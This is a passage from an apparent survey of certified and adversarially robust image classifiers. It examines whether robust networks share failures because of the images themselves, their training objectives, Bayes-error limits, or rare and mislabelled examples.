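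Replacing MN-BaB with OVAL would hardly have changed the counts for the six networks, at least for MTL-IBP, and using both verifiers together would have certified only ten more images at 2/255. Mao and colleagues decided this gain did not justify the much longer running time.

With a much weaker verifier that used only simple interval bounds, MTL-IBP and STAPS would have shared failures on at least 98.6% of the images. Interval bounds give certified accuracies at 2/255 of 0.62% for MTL-IBP and 0.72% for STAPS, compared with about 64% for each with MN-BaB. With MN-BaB, the two networks share failures on at most 35.6% of the images, so most of the overlap under interval bounds would have come from the weaker verifier. The choice of verifier matters far less for the network trained with IBP, since interval bounds certify 54.2% of images and MN-BaB certifies 56.0%.

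### Are the images themselves hard?

Mao and colleagues suggest that each input may have an intrinsic difficulty. If so, they argue, certified training might improve with curriculum learning, which presents training examples in order of difficulty. They also call the shared mistakes "an intrinsic property of certified models", because they appear across different verifiers, architectures and datasets.

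Telling these two explanations apart requires models built in quite different ways, and the six networks are too similar. They were all trained on the same images, with the same architecture, to resist the same kind of ℓ∞ perturbation. Every method uses interval bounds somewhere in its training loss, and all six networks start from weights scaled to keep those bounds from growing. A weakness that comes from interval bounds could therefore appear in all six and be mistaken for a property of the images.

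Adversarially trained networks have no interval bounds in their loss, but they have almost no certificates. Counting the inputs where certification fails would therefore make them appear to share nearly every failure with any other model. Counting successful attacks on each image would be a fairer comparison.

Randomized smoothing would be a stronger test, since it needs no bounds on the network's layers. Mao and colleagues left it out of the shared-failure counts, but they quote the certified accuracy of an adaptive form of smoothing at the same ℓ∞ radii on CIFAR-10. It is at best 52.0% at 2/255 and 14.6% at 8/255, so an image-by-image comparison is possible. The result at 8/255 would need careful interpretation, because the difference in failure rates would keep φ between smoothing and MTL-IBP below 0.56 even if smoothing failed on every image that MTL-IBP did.

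Work on smoothing alone has not filled this gap. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) reports the average and spread of certified accuracy at each radius for 50 smoothed networks that differ in their random seeds, tested on CIFAR-10 singly and in groups of five. Those figures do not show whether the networks fail on the same images.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured difficulty more directly, using twelve fully connected MNIST networks that had received no robust training. For each network and each correctly classified image, they searched 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399 for the critical ε, the largest radius at which the network provably keeps its correct answer. They allowed up to an hour of computing time for each attempt at a proof. If an image's critical ε is small, an attacker can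 easily get the network to misclassify it.

Bosman and colleagues found that networks only partly agreed on which images were difficult. On 100 test images, the rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. On 100 training images, the average was 0.55. The correlation would be 1 if difficulty depended only on the image. Networks with similar architectures tended to agree more. Attacks on the same image often led different networks to different wrong classes.

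For these ordinary networks, difficulty depends partly on the image and partly on the network. This result does not contradict the CTBENCH counts, and the two sets of correlations are not directly comparable. A rank correlation uses the whole order of the images, whereas φ depends only on which images fall on each side of one radius. Bosman and colleagues also left out any image that either network in a pair misclassified, and such images contribute to the overlap in CTBENCH. Still, a correlation of 0.39 is too low to support a single difficulty score that holds for every network, so certified training could have made the six CTBENCH networks more alike than their images alone would.

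### What changes with the random seed

A network's random seed sets its starting weights and the order of its training images. If networks that differ only in their seeds fail on different images, the images can't be the only source of difficulty. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report very large differences between such networks, which seems at first to conflict with a stable set of hard images.

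Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy, and ran a verifier on the first 100 test images. At a radius of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the images per network. The standard deviation across networks was 28.9 percentage points for the certified share but only 0.057 points for natural accuracy. The certified share varied less among ten other networks, trained to recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, with a standard deviation of up to 11.8 points.

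All of these networks had standard training, and the MNIST radii were tiny, at 0.006 to 0.008, or about two brightness steps. The average share of certified images fell from 81.6% to 22.3% over that range. Most images must therefore be close to the limit of what the networks can withstand, so a network can lose a large share of its certificates if its seed makes it slightly less robust across all images.

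Certified training gives much steadier results. Mao and colleagues trained with three seeds and found that the standard deviation of certified accuracy was at most 0.7 points, and between 0.05 and 0.21 on MNIST at 0.3. Kaulen and colleagues also used three seeds and found a maximum of 0.5 points. Le and Cao argue that seed variance casts doubt on the improvements reported in eleven papers, including the one that introduced SABR. The CTBENCH results don't support this for SABR, whose certified accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.62 points.

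Networks can differ in how many images they certify even if the same images are hardest for all of them. Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves and found that the MNIST networks that did well on one half nearly always did well on the other, with correlations between 0.966 and 0.989. The seed seems to have raised or lowered each network's robustness overall. The weaker networks could still fail on all the images that the stronger ones miss, and on many others.

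φ would hide this agreement. Two networks one standard deviation above and below the average at 0.007 would certify about 83% and 25% of the images. Even if the weaker network failed wherever the stronger one did, φ between them could not exceed 0.26.

On the Mars pictures, the correlations between the two halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. The lower values suggest that the seed also affected which images a network could handle, although estimates from ten networks and fifty images per half are rough.

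For certified networks too, a steady number of failures does not show that the same inputs fail each time. Two networks that each fail on 620 MNIST images could share all of those failures or none. We lack a measurement of how much failures overlap between two networks trained by the same method with different seeds. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the disagreement among the six CTBENCH networks comes from their training methods and how much would appear between any two training runs.

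The CTBENCH networks also share a seed, which Mao and colleagues fixed for their main experiments. This may have made the networks' failures more alike, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the overlap. CNN5 and CNN7 share most of their failures even though they have different numbers of layers and so cannot start from identical weights.

No other group appears to have repeated the shared-failure counts. Mao and colleagues have released their code and trained networks, so others could check the counts or add a smoothed model without retraining the six networks. Kaulen and colleagues came closest to a replication when they retrained four of the six methods with different software and a different verifier. On MNIST at 0.3, their best-known settings for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all gave a certified accuracy between 93.4% and 94.0%, close to the CTBENCH results, and they concluded that methods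 based on interval bounds have probably reached a performance barrier there. Such a barrier could come from a fixed set of hard images, or from a limit on how many images these methods can certify, even if each method fails on different ones.

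## How the errors of robust models compare with those of standard models

Comparing the six CTBENCH networks with a standard network can help show whether they share failures because some images are hard or because certified training gives them all the same weakness.

The errors of robust and standard models have to be compared on clean images, because a standard network misclassifies almost every image under attack. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained standard networks that classified 94.5% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and none of them after an attack. On attacked images, such a network would share nearly every error a robust network made, whichever images the robust network got wrong.

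### What the accuracies alone imply

The standard CNN7 network that Mao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 873 of the 10,000 clean test images. Their certified MTL-IBP network for a radius of 8/255 misclassifies 4,572. Even if those include all 873 of the standard network's errors, the standard network correctly classifies at least 3,699 (80.9%) of the images that the certified network gets wrong.

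| Robust network | Clean images misclassified | Standard network is right on at least | Shared errors if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD), 2/255 | 1,133 | 260 (23%) | 99 |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 2,118 | 1,245 (59%) | 185 |
| Adversarial (PGD), 8/255 | 2,129 | 1,256 (59%) | 186 |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 4,572 | 3,699 (81%) | 399 |

Most of the certified networks' errors are therefore on images that the same architecture can learn to classify. Training against larger perturbations explains only part of the loss of accuracy. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network correctly classifies at least 2,443 of the 4,572 images that MTL-IBP misclassifies, so more than half of the certified network's errors are avoidable when training at that radius.

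These figures don't show how many of the standard network's 873 errors the robust network repeats. It could repeat all of them or none, so the error correlation φ between the standard network and MTL-IBP could lie anywhere from −0.28 to 0.34 at 8/255, and from −0.16 to 0.60 at 2/255.

On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the standard network misclassifies 52% of the images and MTL-IBP misclassifies 64%, so both must be wrong on at least 16%. This minimum overlap is not evidence of a common cause, because independent errors would coincide on about 33% of the images.

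No one appears to have published a count of the clean errors that a certified and a standard network share. Mao and colleagues left the standard network out of their shared-failure counts. Counting the shared errors would require only the two networks' predictions on the same 10,000 images. Until someone does this, the evidence has to come from adversarially trained networks and indirect measures of similarity.

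### Are the errors nested?

A robust network might fail on every image that the standard one does, and on many others. Two networks with standard training come close to this pattern when one is weaker than the other. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 ResNet-50 networks, 22 AlexNets and 6 DenseNets on ImageNet and recorded which images each had learned after each pass through the training data. They scored every image by the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over all of training, so images learned early score highest.

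The scores from ResNet-50 and DenseNet had a correlation of 0.97. For ResNet-50 and AlexNet it was 0.87, even though their final error rates were 24% and 45%. The stronger networks first learned the images that the weaker ones could classify, then learned others. If a certified network is simply a weaker network that learns images in the same order but stops earlier, it should repeat nearly all of the standard network's 873 errors.

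Hacohen and colleagues also found that the order depends on the learning method. AdaBoost, which combines many simple linear classifiers, learned the CIFAR-10 examples in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the networks' order. The correlation fell to 0.05 when AdaBoost used features extracted by a neural network. Neural networks had no common order when the labels were random, or on one artificial dataset of overlapping point clouds. Robust training changes the learning method by replacing the loss, and their main experiments did not include it, so we can't assume that robustly trained networks learn examples in the same order.

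Some evidence supports nesting at the level of whole classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* analyses a simple two-class problem and concludes that robust training further reduces performance on the class that was already harder. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares standard and adversarially trained ImageNet networks class by class and reports that they make similar types of mistakes, although adversarial training raised the clean error rate by about half. Class-level results don't establish that the networks fail on the same images, because two networks could each misclassify 30% of cat images but get different ones wrong.

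### Which images robust networks find hard

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, separately attacked 17 published networks on the CIFAR-10 test set. The networks had been trained in various ways to resist ℓ∞ attacks. All 17 failed on the same 2,471 images, and all 17 withstood the attack on another 3,319. On average, a network failed on about 44% of images, so if the networks had failed independently, we would expect less than one image in either group.

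These counts also put a lower limit on the error correlation. Even if the failures on the remaining 4,210 images were spread as evenly as possible, with about eight of the 17 networks failing on each, the average φ between two networks would be about 0.55. The certified networks in CTBENCH had a φ of 0.75 at 8/255, but they shared an architecture.

The standard CNN7 network misclassifies only 873 unaltered test images, so it must classify at least 1,598 of the 2,471 shared failures correctly before they are attacked. Most of the shared failures are therefore not hard for a standard network. They are more often birds, cats, deer and dogs than vehicles, and successful attacks mostly change the predicted class to a similar one, such as from cat to dog or from car to truck. Models also often confuse planes with ships, possibly because both tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

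Seguin and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with standard ones, which Schwinn and colleagues' count from the same year did not include. They took three ResNet-18 networks of each kind and ranked the images in each CIFAR-10 class by each network's confidence. They then counted the images whose positions in two networks' rankings differed by more than half the length of the list. This was true of 1.1% of images when both networks were adversarially trained, and 11.8% when one was adversarially trained and the other was standard.

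If the two rankings were unrelated, 25% of images would be that far apart. The two kinds of network therefore agree somewhat about which images are easy, but much less than adversarially trained networks agree with each other. The adversarially trained networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, whereas the standard networks were confident about a wider variety of pictures.

This makes perfect nesting less likely, but the errors could still be nearly nested, because the ranking measures confidence rather than errors. The standard networks misclassified only 5.5% of images and the adversarially trained ones 26%, so the adversarially trained networks could still have misclassified most of the images that the standard ones did, even if many other images changed places in the ranking. The 1.1% figure also comes from networks that differed only in their random seeds, so it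 doesn't show whether robust networks with different designs would agree as closely.

### Do robust networks converge?

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) argue in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that they would. Their claim is about representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for an image just before its final classification layer. Two networks that detect different features can seem to represent ordinary photographs alike because those features occur together. For example, a network that detects dog fur and one that detects dog ears will both respond to dogs.

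Jones and colleagues compare networks using image inversion. They alter one image until a network gives it nearly the same representation as a target image. The altered image should contain only the target's features that the network uses, so a second network that relies on other features will respond to it differently. On this test, networks of different architectures became more similar as their adversarial robustness increased. In *A better index of similarity*, Jones adds that as a network becomes more robust, it also becomes more similar to networks less robust than itself.

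In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) used a related test on pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They also measured similarity on ordinary images with CKA, a score that reaches 1 when two networks arrange the images in the same way. Each pair has two results for inverted images, because either network can supply the representation to be matched.

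| Pair of networks | CKA on ordinary images | Same class given to inverted images |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard | 0.97 | 52% and 35% |
| Two adversarially trained | 0.94 | 90% and 89% |
| One of each | 0.54 | 56% (matched to the robust network) and 14% (matched to the standard one) |

On ordinary images, the two standard networks were as similar to each other as the two robust networks were, and the mixed pair, one standard and one robust, was much less similar. On inverted images, the robust networks agreed with each other far more than the standard ones did. The bottom row is asymmetric, as Jones and colleagues also found, because a standard network responds to many of the features that a robust network uses, but a robust network does not respond to most of the features that a standard network uses.

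None of this shows that robust networks make the same errors. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) scores two networks as similar if an attack on one also fools the other. Five ResNet-18 networks with different kinds of adversarial training had an average score of 3.15, compared with 3.27 for ResNet-50 networks with different kinds of ordinary training. The two groups used different datasets, so the small gap means little, but there was no sign that adversarial training had made the networks unusually alike.

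Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested whether networks' predictions converge as robustness rises in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They used up to seven architectures on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it and CIFAR-10, with adversarial training at several ℓ2 radii. They measured agreement, the share of images to which two networks assign the same class, right or wrong. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, average agreement fell as robustness rose. The networks' representations did become more similar on ImageNet, but on the other two datasets three of the four similarity measures showed no significant trend.

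### How much of the fall comes from lower accuracy

The average accuracy of the seven ImageNet networks also fell, from 76% with standard training to 63% at the largest radius. If their errors were independent, two networks would both be right on about 57% of images at 76% accuracy and 40% at 63% accuracy. Agreement would therefore drop considerably even if the correlation between errors did not change.

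Klabunde and colleagues ruled out a narrower version of this explanation, in which agreement is low because two networks with different accuracies can't agree on every image. Robust training did widen the differences in accuracy between architectures. But for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, this lowered the highest possible agreement only from 98% to 94%, and the observed agreement was well below that maximum.

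The lowest possible agreement changes much more, falling from 49% to 20% for the same pair, because less accurate networks can disagree on more images. Klabunde and colleagues report that observed agreement rises relative to the range between the two limits. They give this rise little weight because the lower limit describes an unlikely case, in which the networks overlap as little as possible in the images they get right and never make the same wrong guess.

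Raw agreement between two networks can fall even as their errors become more alike, because it also depends on their accuracy. In a made-up example, two networks are each right on 75% of images, their error correlation is 0.5, and they choose the same wrong class on half of the images that both get wrong. They agree on 73% of images. If accuracy falls to 63% and the error correlation rises to 0.6, agreement drops to 68%.

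The published results therefore do not show whether robust ImageNet networks have a smaller or larger proportion of their errors in common than standard ones do. Anyone with the predictions could correct for accuracy by calculating Cohen's κ. At least one network also seems to have trained badly. The DenseNet-161 trained at a radius of 1 had an adversarial accuracy of 13%, compared with 63% for the version trained at a radius of 3, and it would have lowered average agreement among the radius-1 networks.

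Lower accuracy explains only part of the disagreement between robust models. Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final classification layer of the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on clean images, keeping the other layers fixed. The new versions were less accurate than the originals and lost some robustness, yet they agreed with each other more than either the original robust networks or the standard ones did. Pairs that included the weak ResNet-18 were an exception. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from how robust training sets the last layer, even when the layers below have learned similar features.

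Jones and colleagues may therefore be right about the features that robust networks use, at least on ImageNet, but that would not mean the networks fail on the same images.

### Comparison with people

Testing people on the same images is another way to check whether the images themselves are hard. If networks fail on an image because it is ambiguous, people should struggle with it too.

Standard networks' errors are more like each other's than like ours. Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared sixteen ImageNet networks with human observers and found that the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than the humans' errors were. The highest error consistency (κ) between two networks was 0.793, and they concluded that ensembles of such networks may be less effective than one would like. On *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily distorted images, κ between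 more recent vision models and people is still only 0.15 to 0.45.

Adversarial training makes a network's errors only slightly more like people's. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023), it raised the κ between a ResNet-18 and people from 0.19 to 0.23, while the network's accuracy on clean images fell from 70% to about 53%.

In a later and more demanding test, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as lion and race car. Ten people judged each picture, choosing between those two classes.

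Reznik and colleagues used four classifiers to make the pictures. On pictures aimed at them, these classifiers matched individual human answers 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. The majority answer of the other participants matched 85% to 87% of the time. Even on pictures that were unambiguous to people, with all ten choosing the same class, the classifiers stayed near chance.

Reznik and colleagues then showed the pictures to 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. On average, these classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3% of judgments and with each other on 67.2%, whereas two people agreed on 81.3%. These figures imply that a typical classifier matched the majority human answer on roughly 73% of pictures. Two such classifiers would agree on about 61% if their errors were independent, so the observed 67.2% means that their errors were correlated,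 but only weakly, with a κ of around 0.2.

That is far below the correlations for robust networks under attack. But the pictures exist because two robust classifiers disagreed about them, so other robust classifiers were likely to disagree about them too. The pictures also lie well outside the small neighbourhoods of natural images in which adversarial training controls a network's answers. Reznik and colleagues tested no standard networks, so their study does not show whether robust training made the classifiers more or less like people.

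### Common weaknesses outside the radius

Blur, fog and changes of lighting usually alter an image by more than any certified radius allows, but some researchers had expected robust training to help with them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer, Ford and colleagues, 2019) linked a network's adversarial examples to its errors on images with random noise, which suggested that the two kinds of robustness should improve together.

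Mao and colleagues tested this for certified networks with MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10-C, which does much the same to colour photographs. None of the networks had seen the corruptions in training. Certified training helped with many of the corruptions, especially local changes such as blur, noise and pixelation. On MNIST-C, it did better than adversarial training when only the edges of a digit remained, and worse when a stripe crossed the image.

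But both kinds of robust network held up less well than standard ones to changes in brightness and contrast. On the corruptions where certified training didn't help, adversarial training usually didn't either. Mao and colleagues suggest that robustness to some corruptions conflicts with adversarial robustness. Networks with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better on corrupted images.

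Their scoring favours the certified networks on CIFAR-10. They divide each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones, which doesn't penalise low clean accuracy. An MTL-IBP network for 8/255 that kept 95% of its clean accuracy would classify 52% of the corrupted images correctly, while a standard network that kept only 60% would classify 55% correctly. This is much less of a problem on MNIST, because all the networks have similar clean accuracies.

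This may be one reason why results on ImageNet look worse. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* uses plain error rates and found that adversarial training raised the average error on corrupted images by 23%. The standard network did better on most kinds and strengths of corruption. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) also notes that robust models can do worse than standard ones on fog and brightness.

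The losses in accuracy can be large. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, a ResNet-18's accuracy on images with altered contrast fell from 72% to 28% after ℓ2 adversarial training. Its accuracy on silhouettes rose from 42% to 61%, which fits the view that robust networks rely more on shape. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) changed the background behind an object and found that a standard ResNet-50 was right on 22.3% of the images, compared with 12.3% for an adversarially trained one. This result agrees with Seguin and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks are most confident about objects on plain backgrounds.

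These tests report each network's accuracy under each corruption but not which images it gets wrong, so they do not measure error correlation. They do show that robust networks tend to be weak against the same kinds of corruption, and that standard networks are often more accurate under them. A second robust model may therefore add little protection against a change in lighting, which is one reason to consider pairing a robust model with a standard one.

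## Why robust training leaves the same inputs unprotected

Robust networks share many failures on images that a standard network classifies correctly before an attack. Some possible causes lie in the images themselves, since no training method can make an ambiguous picture clear. Others lie in how researchers train and compare robust models, which they could change. Most of the evidence consists of average accuracies, which can show that a cause makes models less robust, but not that it makes two models fail on the same inputs.

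### Inputs that no classifier can get right

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the data limit certified accuracy, whatever the training method. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. If 70% of such photographs show cats, the best a classifier can do is answer "cat" every time and be wrong on the other 30%. The average of this unavoidable error over all inputs is the Bayes error:

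β = E[1 − maxₖ P(k | x)]

Here P(k | x) is the probability that input x belongs to class k.

Robustness makes the limit stricter, because the classifier has to give the right answer everywhere within the perturbation radius of each input. Suppose inputs are points on a line, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 1 to 2. The Bayes error is zero, but any useful classifier has to switch from A to B somewhere. At a radius of 0.1, it cannot be robust for inputs within 0.1 of the switch, so at least 10% of inputs must fail.

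Different classifiers can leave different inputs unprotected. A classifier that switches at 0.9 fails only on class A inputs between 0.8 and 1, while one that switches at 1.1 fails only on class B inputs between 1 and 1.2. Both have the lowest possible failure rate, yet they share no failures. A limit on accuracy therefore doesn't by itself explain why models fail on the same inputs. Combining the two classifiers doesn't remove the limit, because the combination is also a classifier.

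To extend the argument to any data, Zhang and Sun blur the distribution by moving each input to a random point within the radius and keeping its label. If a classifier is right everywhere around an input, it is also right on the moved copies, so no classifier's robust accuracy can exceed the best possible accuracy on the blurred data. They prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. For two interlocking crescents of points, the Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24%.

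They then tighten the limit by counting inputs near a class boundary. For real images, they first estimate how each class is distributed by placing a small smooth bump on every sample image and adding the bumps together. They blur the result, assign each point to its most likely class, and count every point within the perturbation radius of a boundary as a failure. For points farther away, they add the remaining chance of a wrong label. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, this gives an unavoidable error of about 32.5%, so certified accuracy could not exceed 67.49%.

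Kaulen and colleagues' best result with certified training, about 64.5%, is close to this limit, but there are good reasons to doubt the limit itself. It should apply to every classifier, with or without a certificate, yet Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood attack on 72.41% of the test images. Both figures can be right only if about 490 of those images have a successful attack that nobody has found.

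People are also a counterexample. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* that humans are arguably robust classifiers. A change of two brightness steps is almost invisible, so a person who recognises a picture will also recognise nearly every altered version, and people's robust error should not be far above their ordinary error. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error of their two image datasets at only 3.1% to 5.2%.

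The estimate may be too pessimistic because the smooth bumps can overlap where real photographs do not. Two CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes would conflict at 2/255 only if they were within four brightness steps of each other in all 3,072 pixel values. The calculation also measures the margin around only one boundary, the best one for the blurred data, and a robust classifier may do better with another. If class B in the example above ran from 1 to 3, the formula would give an unavoidable error of about 6.8%, but a classifier that switched at 1.1 would fail on only 5%.

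Zhang and Sun acknowledge the objection that real classes are well separated. They reply that cameras and compression lose information, and that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed about more than a third of the images. This is good evidence that the Bayes error is above zero, but most of the 32.5% comes from the boundary calculation. Some shared failures are surely unavoidable, but 67.49% is not a reliable estimate of the limit.

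### Mislabelled and rare examples

Standard training usually fits every label in the training set, including wrong ones. If someone has labelled an image of a cat as "dog", the network learns to classify that image as a dog, even though the images near it show cats. An attacker can then fool the network by altering a nearby cat image so that it is closer to the mislabelled one.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose much of the data lies in small clusters, each containing one class, and there are enough training examples for every cluster to contain a wrong label. Any classifier that fits all the labels can then be attacked anywhere in those clusters with a perturbation of at most twice the cluster's radius. A robust network therefore cannot fit all the wrong labels.

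A rare example can look just like a mislabelled one. An unusual dog among ordinary pictures of other animals is as isolated as a cat with the wrong label. Standard training memorises both, and memorising the dog helps the model classify a similar dog in the test set. Robust training may fit neither, in which case the model misclassifies the similar dog too.

To test the first half of this account, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set. A standard network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one made 997 training errors, 994 of them on mislabelled images. But about 8,100 of the 60,000 training labels would have been wrong, allowing for random labels that happened to be right, so the adversarially trained network would still have fitted nearly 90% of the wrong labels.

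To identify rare examples, Sanyal and colleagues used a score called self-influence, which measures how much less likely a network is to classify a training image correctly if that image is left out of training. A high score means that the other training images do little to help the network classify that one. On average, the scores were higher for training images that a standard network classified correctly and an adversarially trained network did not. The test images that the adversarially trained network misclassified also tended to depend heavily on one training image. Several of the training and test pairs they show are nearly identical, and the adversarially trained network got both images wrong.

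This could explain why robust models share failures, since networks trained on the same images lack the same rare examples. However, the experiments used adversarial training and a related method, TRADES, but not certified training. Sanyal and colleagues also compared robust networks with standard ones, and did not check whether two robust networks leave the same images unfitted. Their averages do not show how many test errors come from rarity. They found that training with labels that divide each class into subclasses improved robust accuracy, so a network may be able to learn some unusual examples without memorising them.

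### Objectives that reward easy inputs

The way researchers measure progress may also have led them to develop models that give hard inputs little protection. In randomized smoothing, the usual score is the average certified radius. Sun and colleagues show that this score depends far more on easy inputs than on hard ones.

The reason is the formula for the certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is the most common class's share of the noisy copies. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.1. Raising it from 0 to 0.76 adds about the same amount, because the radius stays at zero until p_A passes 0.5. A method can therefore improve its score more by making a nearly perfect answer slightly steadier than by correcting an image that the network usually gets wrong.

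Researchers use the average radius to choose between training methods, although the methods do not maximise it directly because it is calculated by counting and has no useful gradient. Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that changed the base model and claimed the best results. Seven based that claim on the average radius alone.

The methods selected in this way favour easy inputs. Sun and colleagues compared them with Gaussian training, which trains on noisy copies of the images. They measured the average gradient size, which indicates how strongly an image affects the network's weights, for easy images (p_A above 0.5) and hard ones (p_A below 0.5). With Gaussian training, the average for easy images was 0.45 times the average for hard images. With CAT-RS, the best existing method by average radius, it was 4.28 times. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS raised the average radius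 from 0.562 to 0.757 but lowered certified accuracy at radius zero from 68.7% to 62.3%.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether ignoring hard images would be enough to produce similar progress. They trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 images for 60 or 70 of its 150 passes through the data. They then estimated p_A for every training image from 100 noisy copies, removed the images whose estimate was below 0.4 or 0.5, and trained on the rest. They kept the total number of training steps the same.

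| Noise σ | Training images kept | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy at radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.486 → 0.515 | 81.3% → 81.2% | 32.4% → 36.8% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.525 → 0.627 | 65.7% → 68.4% | 32.5% → 39.4% |
| 1.0 | 58% | 0.534 → 0.665 | 51.5% → 46.8% | 29.4% → 33.1% |

Discarding images improved the average radius at every noise level, but its effect on accuracy at radius zero is less clear. The rise at σ = 0.5 may come from a weak baseline, since another Gaussian-trained network in the same study reached 68.7%. At σ = 1.0, where the procedure removed 42% of the images, accuracy at radius zero clearly fell. When Sun and colleagues also gave more weight to easy images and chose the noise adversarially, they achieved the best average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels.

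If several research groups optimise for the same score, their models may well leave the same images unprotected. Sun and colleagues did not test this, because they compared only the number of images with a low p_A under each method. The average radius also cannot explain the overlap among the six CTBENCH networks, because researchers judge those methods by certified accuracy at a fixed radius, which gives every certified image the same weight.

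### How attacks make hard examples harder

Adversarial training can widen the gap between easy and hard examples even without any such bias in the score. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a simple linear classifier. How strongly training pushes the classifier to correct an example depends on 1 − s(d), where d is the example's distance from the decision boundary and s is the S-shaped logistic function. This value is 0.27 for a hard example at distance 1 and 0.02 for an easy one at distance 4. An attack that moves both 0.5 closer to the boundary widens the gap, because it raises the hard example's value by 0.11, to 0.38, and the easy one's by only 0.01, to 0.03.

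Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10. As the perturbation radius grew, the average error on the 10,000 hardest training images rose sharply, but on the 10,000 easiest it barely moved. They also trained networks on only one of these groups:

| Training images | Standard training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, adversarial accuracy |
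|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

With standard training, networks learned about as much from the hard images as from the easy ones. But a network adversarially trained on the hard images was right less than 10% of the time under attack, which is worse than random guessing.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues gives more direct evidence of shared failures. When they included the 5,000 hardest images in adversarial training, the network could learn to withstand attacks on all of them. When they left these images out, the network failed on nearly all of them, although it would withstand attacks on about 50% of ordinary test images. The difficulty ranking came from other training runs, yet it predicted where this network would fail. The hardest images must therefore be largely the same across adversarially trained networks,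 though this could be due to the training method as well as the images.

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) provides similar evidence. Liu and colleagues ranked training images by their average loss under attack throughout training, and report that the ranking hardly depends on the network's architecture or the length of training. The easiest images in each class looked alike, while the hardest were varied, and some were ambiguous or mislabelled. By contrast, Bosman and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.39 between networks with standard training. The two studies measured difficulty differently, but robust training may make the difficulty of images more consistent across networks.

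Both groups found that trying to fit these images can make the network less robust on others. Liu and colleagues divided the training images into ten groups by difficulty and tracked the loss on each. The network learned the easy images first, and its adversarial accuracy on the test set fell later, as it began to fit the hardest ones. When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest images from training, adversarial accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, while natural accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Giving random labels to the 5,000 hardest images made little difference to adversarial accuracy, so the network had apparently learned almost nothing about robustness from their correct labels.

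Hard images can still be useful in training. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, removing more than about 20% of the training set reversed the gain, and Liu and colleagues found that harder images helped if training stopped before the network overfitted. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the hard images but training the network to be less certain of an image's label the harder the image is. This may improve average robustness, but if it works by reducing the emphasis on hard images during training, it will not make the network any more robust on them. Two networks trained this way could each be more robust on average and still fail on the same hard inputs.

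### Differences between classes

Robust models protect some classes much better than others. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.12 in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.12, the classifier's certified accuracy was 71.4% overall but only 38% on the worst class. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1, the figures were 23.4% and 2%. They also cite earlier work on adversarial training where the differences between classes grew with the perturbation radius.

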